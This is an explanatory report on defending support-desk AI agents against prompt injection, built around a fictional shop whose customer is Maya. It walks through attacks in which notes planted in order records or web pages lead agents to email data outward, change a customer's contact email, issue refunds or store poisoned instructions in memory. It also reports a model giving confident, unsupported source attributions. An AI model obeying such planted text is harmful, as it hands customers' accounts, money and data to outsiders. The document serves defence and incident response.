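CaMeL protects a single agent, but many support desks use several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. Each agent used CaMeL, with no extra rules for particular tools. A user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague, and an instruction planted in the database told it to email the data to an outside address as well.

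The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. In a shop, the same could happen when one agent turns emails into tickets and another acts on the tickets.

The researchers' solution sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. Across their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The weakness therefore exists but was rare in their tests. Allowing messages only to approved recipients might also have stopped the demonstrated attack.

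### A furniture shop's chatbot

Plan-then-execute, the dual-model pattern and CaMeL all treat the user's request as trusted. They can protect Maya from an outsider, but a dishonest customer writes directly to the model that makes the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this problem in a case study of a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions, files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders.

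For this chatbot they suggest the action-selector pattern, in which the model only matches a customer's message to an entry on a list of approved requests. Software then carries out the request and sends the result to the customer without showing it to the model. At the fictional shop, Maya's message might match "start a return for a damaged item". The note on her order would be harmless because no model would read it. A dishonest customer could trigger only requests that the shop had already judged safe for any customer. However, the agent can't explain what an order record says, and it turns away reasonable requests that aren't on the list.

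The researchers propose that if the model has to write up the result, the software should first remove the customer's message from the context. In their example, a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the message into a database search, and the software then deletes the message. When the model writes the reply, its context contains the search and the prices but not the instruction. Deleting the message also removes details a good reply might need, such as the customer's explanation of what went wrong.

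The case study treats planted text as a low risk because it assumes that the chatbot searches only internal information and no product reviews. The fictional shop doesn't meet that assumption, because strangers can write in its delivery notes. The shop would need to keep those notes away from the model or treat every order record as untrusted.

### AgentVisor's three checks

Unlike the designs described so far, AgentVisor, which Ying and colleagues presented in April 2026, leaves the agent unchanged and has a second model audit each tool call. The auditor receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short history of earlier calls, but not the raw text the tools returned. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal and whether the arguments match what the user specified.

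When a call fails a check, the auditor sends the agent the reason, and the agent gets one chance to propose a different call. Agents under indirect attack completed 66.7% of users' tasks with this step and 13.3% without it.

In tests with a GPT-4o agent, the most successful indirect attack worked 45.1% of the time without a defence and 0.7% with AgentVisor. Across all tests, the researchers report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average loss in completed tasks of 1.45%. Tasks without an attack took about 1.4 times as long with AgentVisor as without it. This is a much smaller penalty than Ma and colleagues measured for CaMeL, though the two studies used different models and attacks.

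The protection is also weaker because the auditor is itself a language model, which an attacker might fool. The researchers mostly used handwritten attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such results can mean little once attackers adapt. The direct attacks tried to swap one language task for another, which is unlike a customer arguing for a refund. Under the published procedure, the software also carries out the agent's revised call without a second audit. A shop could easily add one, and should still run its refund checks after it.

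### Whether a support agent can satisfy the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for deciding when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers agents that can make changes, such as issuing refunds.

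The shop's agent has all three properties. It has to accept untrustworthy inputs, because customers write to it. Without access to private data or sensitive systems, it could explain the returns policy and open a ticket but couldn't look up Maya's lamp. The most useful agent that clearly satisfies the rule can read the customer's order and answer questions about it, while refunds and account changes go through a form or a member of staff. Even that agent could show a customer a false message, as bunq's assistant did. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's replies.

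An agent that issues refunds can comply only through the exception for validation. The four checks on Maya's refund are arguably a reliable means of validation because they use the shop's records and don't depend on the model. Meta doesn't define "reliable", so the shop has to decide whether the checks qualify.

Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that asks a human to confirm before it books or pays. This works well if the assistant serves the person who confirms. But a shop's customer may be the attacker, so staff have to approve large refunds.

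### When human approval works

Human approval works best when there are few decisions to review, the reviewer has evidence from outside the conversation, and a mistake would cost more than the review. A staff member who compares a $400 refund request with the order, the payment and the customer's earlier refunds can notice things that no fixed rule covers, such as a customer's third request in a month for a refund on a broken lamp.

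Reviewers become less attentive as they check more refunds. Suppose the shop pays 4,000 refunds a month, of which 100 exceed $100 and 4 result from attacks. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 200 hours, and the reviewer would see 999 genuine refunds for every one caused by an attack. Reviewing only those over $100 would take five hours. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Willison adds that fatigue affects careful people too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

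The agent's account of the case can also mislead the reviewer. If an injection has led the agent to treat a refund as approved by a supervisor, the agent may repeat this in its summary, and the reviewer then reads the attacker's claim in the company's own system. The approval screen should therefore take the customer's name, the amount, the recipient and the refund history directly from the records. The agent's explanation can appear below them, labeled as the agent's.

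A reviewer can miss an attack even when the details shown are accurate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an outgoing email can carry private data in characters that don't appear on the screen, so even a careful reviewer would approve it. Software should strip such characters before anyone sees the message.

### Which checks each action needs

A shop can avoid most approvals by matching its checks to the harm each action could cause. These are reasonable minimums for the fictional shop.

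| Action | Identity | Checks by ordinary software | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question | None | Agent has access only to published information; replies can link only to the shop's own site | None |
| Read an order | Login session | Order belongs to the customer; tool returns only the fields the agent needs, without free-text notes | None |
| Small refund, up to $100 | Login session | Ownership, eligibility, amount and repetition; money goes to the original payment method | None |
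| Large refund, over $100 | Login session | The same checks, with a separate limit for approved refunds | Staff member who sees the records |
| Change of email, password or phone number | Login session and a fresh second proof of identity | Change stays pending; software notifies the existing contact address | Customer, through the old address and outside the chat |

### What still gets through

The refund software can confirm that Maya bought a lamp and that it arrived six days ago, but it can't verify that the lamp was broken, so a dishonest customer can make the same claim and pass every check. The monthly limit caps the loss at $100 per account, but someone with 50 accounts could still take $5,000 a month. Requiring a photo would deter some dishonest customers, though people can fake photos.

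The agent can also make false statements, such as a written promise of a $400 refund that the refund software will block. The shop can reduce this risk by having software display each refund's status from the payment records and telling customers that only this display confirms a payment.

An attack can also misuse an action that the rules permit. If Maya asks for a replacement lamp, a planted note might lead the agent to refund her instead. She owns the order, the item is eligible and the amount is correct, so the software issues the refund. The shop could prevent this by asking her to confirm that she wants a refund, but this would add a step for every honest customer.

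Finally, the rules can be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds are limited to "$500 or less", but the accompanying rule allows only amounts under $500. This mistake would only block a legitimate refund of exactly $500, but the opposite mistake could pay out a refund that the shop meant to block. AWS also lets customers write rules in ordinary language, which makes it easier for a rule to differ from what its author intended. Before relying on its own limit, the shop should submit test refunds of $99.99, $100 and $100.01 and check that the software refuses only the last one.

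## Detecting and repairing an attack that got partway

A refund limit may stop an attack only after the agent has changed something. Suppose the fictional shop has installed its refund checks but still lets the agent change a contact email without the customer's approval. One Friday afternoon, an outsider leaves a new note on Maya's order, instructing the agent to change her contact email to the outsider's address and then refund $400 as store credit. The shop sends store credit as a code to the contact address.

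| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Maya logs in and reports that her lamp arrived broken | Her message enters the context |
| 14:02 | Agent looks up order 123 | Software returns the record, with a note that someone left through the public form two days earlier |
| 14:03 | Agent requests a change of contact email | Account software accepts |
| 14:03 | Agent requests a $400 store credit | Refund software refuses, because the limit is $100 |
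| 14:04 | Agent tells Maya that her refund will take a little longer | Maya leaves the chat |
| 14:31 | Outsider uses a password-reset link sent to the new address | Website opens a login session on Maya's account |

### What to record

A manager who read only the chat transcript would see Maya's complaint and a polite reply about a delay. The email change, the refused credit and the outsider's login all happened outside the conversation.

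To reconstruct an attack that got partway, the shop has to log every tool call the model proposes, with its arguments, its result and the rule that allowed or refused it. Payment records normally contain only refunds that the shop paid, so refused calls need their own log. The shop also needs to record where each piece of context came from, including who could have written it and when. Anyone can type a name into a chat, so the shop should record the account in the login session and how the customer proved their identity. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that links a single tool call's session and user to the model version, the agent's plan, the credential it used and the version of the policy that authorised the call.

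*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a list of events in order may show that an agent read a web page and then sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. The shop can often find the source by searching everything the agent had read before the tool call. For example, the new address on Maya's account appears in the order note but in none of her messages.

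Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested how well language models trace a value in an agent's tool call back to its source. They took 64 tool calls from the logs of agents in a simulated bank and picked one value in each, such as the recipient's account number. The agents had listed the inputs behind each call under short labels, such as "in-3". In 28 cases, nobody could tell which record the agent had cited without a table linking labels to records, which the researchers withheld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have answered that the evidence was insufficient, but in 26 of those cases it gave a definite answer, such as naming a source.

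Twenty-two of those 26 answers happened to be right, so a reviewer who checked them against the full logs would have thought Sonnet reliable. When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave correct and supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that matched text exactly and looked up labels in the table made no mistakes in the 64 cases, with or without the table, because it reported missing evidence as missing.

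The agents' own explanations were little help. GPT-5.6 Luna, a second model, found every earlier record containing the value in 60 cases when given only the tool log, and in 55 when also given the agent's explanation and list of sources. Sonnet's count fell from 64 to 63. The study covers only exact matches in one simulated bank, so it can't show how to trace a claim that an agent has paraphrased. A match also doesn't prove that the record caused the call, although an address that appears nowhere else is hard to explain any other way.

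The log should be in storage that the agent's credentials can't edit. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, treats a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the session transcript as a possible sign that someone altered the transcript. An investigator can notice this mismatch only if the logs and the transcript are separate.

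### Keeping personal data out of the log

A log that copied everything the agent read would become a second customer database, full of addresses and complaints. The shop can reduce this risk by recording which version of a record the agent read, such as version 3 of the note on order 123, without copying its text. The table in the study by Yun and colleagues worked this way, restoring the missing link between a label and a record without adding any text from users or documents.

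A reference is useless if the original is gone, and an outsider might edit the note after the attack. The shop therefore has to keep the version the agent read, preferably in separate storage that only investigators can open. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* includes a hash of the context, a short fingerprint computed from the text, which an investigator can use to confirm that a saved copy matches what the agent read. Hashing doesn't hide short values such as phone numbers, because someone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

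Passwords, login codes and full card numbers have no use in an investigation, and software should remove them before writing the log. The shop also has to decide when to delete the rest. If it deletes the text after a week, it can't trace an attack it discovers after a month. A reasonable compromise is to keep the list of events longer than the text.

### Signals of a partial attack

The refused store credit is the most visible sign of trouble on Maya's account. In the invented example used earlier to explain an attack's stages, the software rejected four harmful calls for every one it accepted. An outsider who attacks many accounts will therefore probably leave some refusals in the log, even if the successful calls look ordinary.

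| Signal | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused calls | A $400 credit on a $40 order | Count them by session, account and tool |
| Call unrelated to the request | An email change when the customer asked about a lamp | A model compares the call with the customer's messages |
| Value from an untrusted source | A new address that appears only in an order note | Search for the exact text |
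| Near-identical attempts across accounts | The same note on several orders | Count exact copies; use a model to find reworded ones |
| Unusual refund totals | Many refunds just under the $100 limit | Add them up and compare with a normal day |
| Promise without a payment | A reply says $400 is on its way, but no refund exists | A model finds the promise; software checks the payment records |

Counting refunds is simple, and nothing written in a message can make the counter miscount. Suppose the shop normally pays three refunds a day of between $90 and $100. If refunds are independent, ten or more in one day would happen by chance about once in two and a half years. A faulty batch of lamps could produce the same total, so a high count shows staff which refunds to investigate but doesn't establish that anyone attacked the shop.

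A refused call can also result from an ordinary agent mistake. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) warns that prompt injection and ordinary malfunction are difficult to tell apart afterwards without a trace of how the agent reached its decision. Real attacks are rare, so most alerts on single refusals would be false. The shop might just log those and alert staff only when a refusal comes within ten minutes of an account change. That rule would have caught the attack on Maya at 14:03.

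A model or a person has to understand the conversation to decide whether an email change is related to a broken lamp. A model that reviews conversations may read the planted note too, so it should have no tools, and its output should go only to staff.

*AIR* (2026) proposes checking rules after each step an agent completes, which allows a response during the conversation. The agent then carries out the containment and recovery itself. This may work for accidents, but after an injection the agent's context still contains the attacker's text, so ordinary software should freeze Maya's account.

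### Responding to the attack on Maya's account

A staff member opens the alert at 15:10 and freezes the account. The freeze ends all login sessions, including the outsider's, and blocks orders, refunds and further changes. They also switch off the agent's email tool for every customer, because the same note may be on other orders. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends isolating the agent at this point by revoking its credentials and freezing its queues. It also recommends preserving the logs, conversations, retrieved text and saved memory. The note is the main evidence, so the shop should save a copy before removing it from the order.

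Staff next need to find other conversations in which the agent read the same note. They search for its text and find identical notes on 19 other orders. The agent has read seven of them and changed the email address on two more accounts. It never attempted a refund in those two conversations, so no refused call would have led staff to them. Searching all account records for the outsider's address is a second check, in case some notes were worded differently.

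These searches are quick only if the shop has kept the links between records and actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that every outside effect of an agent, such as a payment or a message, should point back to the records that justified it. When someone discovers a bad record, the operator has a limited list of effects to repair.

Staff cancel the password the outsider set and any unused reset links, and restore the old contact email. They also check whether the outsider changed the phone number or delivery address, since either could provide another way in. Removing the agent's permission to change email addresses prevents the same misuse of its company credential. Replacing the credential wouldn't, because the note made the agent use it without revealing it, and a new one could be misused the same way. If an attacker may have seen the credential, as could happen with an agent that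 runs code, the shop has to replace it.

The shop then contacts Maya at her old email address and by phone. She needs to know what changed, what the outsider could see, and that someone may use her order details to make a fake message from the shop more convincing. She still has a broken lamp, and staff should pay her the $40.

Finally, the shop adds the attack to its tests, as *SoK* recommends. It also tests reworded notes and the same instruction in an email. The shop can restore the email tool once changes require the customer's approval outside the chat.

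### Undoing steps in the right order

Database researchers worked out how to repair half-finished work long before language models existed. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were concerned with tasks that take hours and lock records that other users need. They proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of smaller transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all. Every transaction T has a compensating transaction C that undoes it. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

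T1, T2, …, Tn

or

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

In the second sequence, the task stops after step j, and the system undoes the completed steps in reverse order. In the attack on Maya's account, T1 was the email change, T2 was the new password and T3 was the outsider's login. Staff therefore end the outsider's session, cancel the new password and then restore the original email address. If they restored the email address first, the outsider would still be logged in and might change it again.

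A compensating transaction doesn't necessarily return the database to its earlier state. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of canceling an airline seat. The system subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It can't write back the old number, because other passengers may have booked in the meantime. Similarly, if Maya had noticed the change to her email address and entered a third one herself, restoring the old address would erase her correction. The software should restore the old address only if the outsider's is still there.

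They also distinguish backward recovery, which undoes completed steps, from forward recovery, which finishes the missing ones. Maya's case needs both, because the shop has to undo what the agent did for the outsider and finish what she asked for.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply the idea to AI agents. Their software logs each tool call and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "cancelFlight" for "bookFlight". When a step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the software runs the reversals from the log. It assumes that a tool with no known reversal had no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It would be dangerous for a shop, because sending a message has side effects but can't be reversed. Their design also relies on detecting an error, and the account software treated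 the change to Maya's email as a success.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a compensating action, which reverses an earlier one, requires its own authorisation. Otherwise an attacker who lost control of an account might get the agent to undo the repair.

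An operator's agent software may not include any of this. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back changes.

### What the shop can't take back

| Effect of the attack | Can the shop reverse it? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pending refund | Yes, until the money leaves | Cancel it |
| Unused store credit | Yes | Void the code |
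| Completed refund or spent credit | Partly | Ask for repayment or accept the loss |
| Changed contact email | Yes, but not what happened in the meantime | Restore it and check later logins |
| Message or promise sent to a customer | No | Send a correction, or honour the promise |
| Disclosed personal data | No | Warn the customer and limit misuse |

Delaying an action can make it reversible. If a shop holds refunds for an hour before sending the money, staff who respond to an alert within that hour can cancel them. A delay doesn't work as well for chat replies, because customers expect an immediate answer.

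A correction may also arrive too late. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an AI support bot at the coding company Cursor told a developer in April 2025 that each subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed, but the claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before the company's correction reached users. Nobody had attacked the bot, but a false statement caused by an injection could spread the same way.

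### Where injected text can survive

After staff restore Maya's account, the attacker's text may still be elsewhere. The agent may have copied part of the note into a support ticket, where it looks like the shop's own summary. If an attacker posts an injection as a comment on a help page, deleting the comment may not remove it from search results, because many search systems keep their own copy of each page. The shop has to rebuild that copy and check that a search no longer returns the text.

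Injected instructions are hardest to remove from saved memory. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) demonstrates an attack on a travel assistant that the researchers built with Amazon's Bedrock Agents. At the end of each session, a language model summarised the conversation, and the software added the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. A user gave the assistant a link to a web page containing hidden instructions. The assistant answered normally, but the hidden instructions got into the summary. In a later session, the assistant followed them and sent the user's conversation history to an outside server without telling the user.

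Someone reviewing the first conversation would have found nothing wrong with the assistant's replies. The memory also moved the attacker's text from a web page, which there is some reason to distrust, into the instructions the model is most likely to follow. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days, so the harm could come long after the injection.

The researchers left Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks off, and Amazon told them that it is effective when turned on. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack was limited to one person. Still, the demonstration shows why a shop that deletes a planted note should also check every memory the agent saved after reading it.

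If each memory entry lists the sessions and records it came from, staff can delete only the affected entries. Otherwise they may have to delete everything the agent saved about a customer since it first encountered the note. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, still lists cleaning up poisoned memory and notifying others affected by an attack among the directions for future research.

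### When the shop has to report a breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers the shop if it is based in the EU or sells to people there. A business must report a personal data breach to its data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the business must also tell the affected people directly.

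The law's definition of a breach includes unauthorised changes to personal data as well as unauthorised access, so the change to Maya's email would count even if the outsider had never logged in. The refused store credit doesn't count, because it didn't expose or change any personal data. If staff confirm the breach at 15:30 on Friday, the shop has until 15:30 on Monday to report it, since weekends count. It can send an initial report and add the other two accounts later. If an outside company runs the agent and discovers the breach, that company has to notify the shop without undue delay.

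The EU may loosen these rules. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU agreed a position that would require a report to the authority only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, and would allow 96 hours to submit it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position. Until a new law takes effect, the 72-hour rule applies.

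### Who pays for what the agent says

An attack that produces only a false promise may still cost the shop money. The best-known ruling on a support chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. It concerned an error the chatbot made without being attacked.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline didn't grant the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. It awarded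 Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal relied on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care, so PYMNTS goes too far when it writes that the ruling made companies liable for their AI systems' statements whatever the cause. Business Law Today notes that the ruling was not a court decision.

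In prompt injection cases, the same test would probably distinguish customers who attack the agent from customers harmed by someone else's attack. A dishonest customer who manipulates the agent into promising $400 would struggle to show that they reasonably relied on a promise they knew was unauthorised. Maya would have a stronger claim if a planted note led the agent to tell her that the shop would pay for a replacement from another store, and she bought one. The dispute would then depend on whether the shop had taken reasonable care, and its tests, limits and logs would be evidence on that question.

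Not all later rulings have gone against the company. In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim against the provider of a general AI app. The app had given a user a wrong university address and promised ¥100,000 if the answer was wrong. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, the court held that such a promise doesn't bind the provider, and that liability for errors depends on whether the provider took reasonable measures. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't treat the chatbot's statement as a binding contract either, and both decisions depended on how careful the company had been.

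A German court was stricter with Google, whose AI-written search summaries had falsely accused two publishers of running scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check the linked sources, according to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is challenging the ruling. That case concerned search results and harm to people who weren't using the service. None of these rulings involved prompt injection, so it is unclear how a court would divide the loss between a business and a customer when an outsider caused the agent's false statement.
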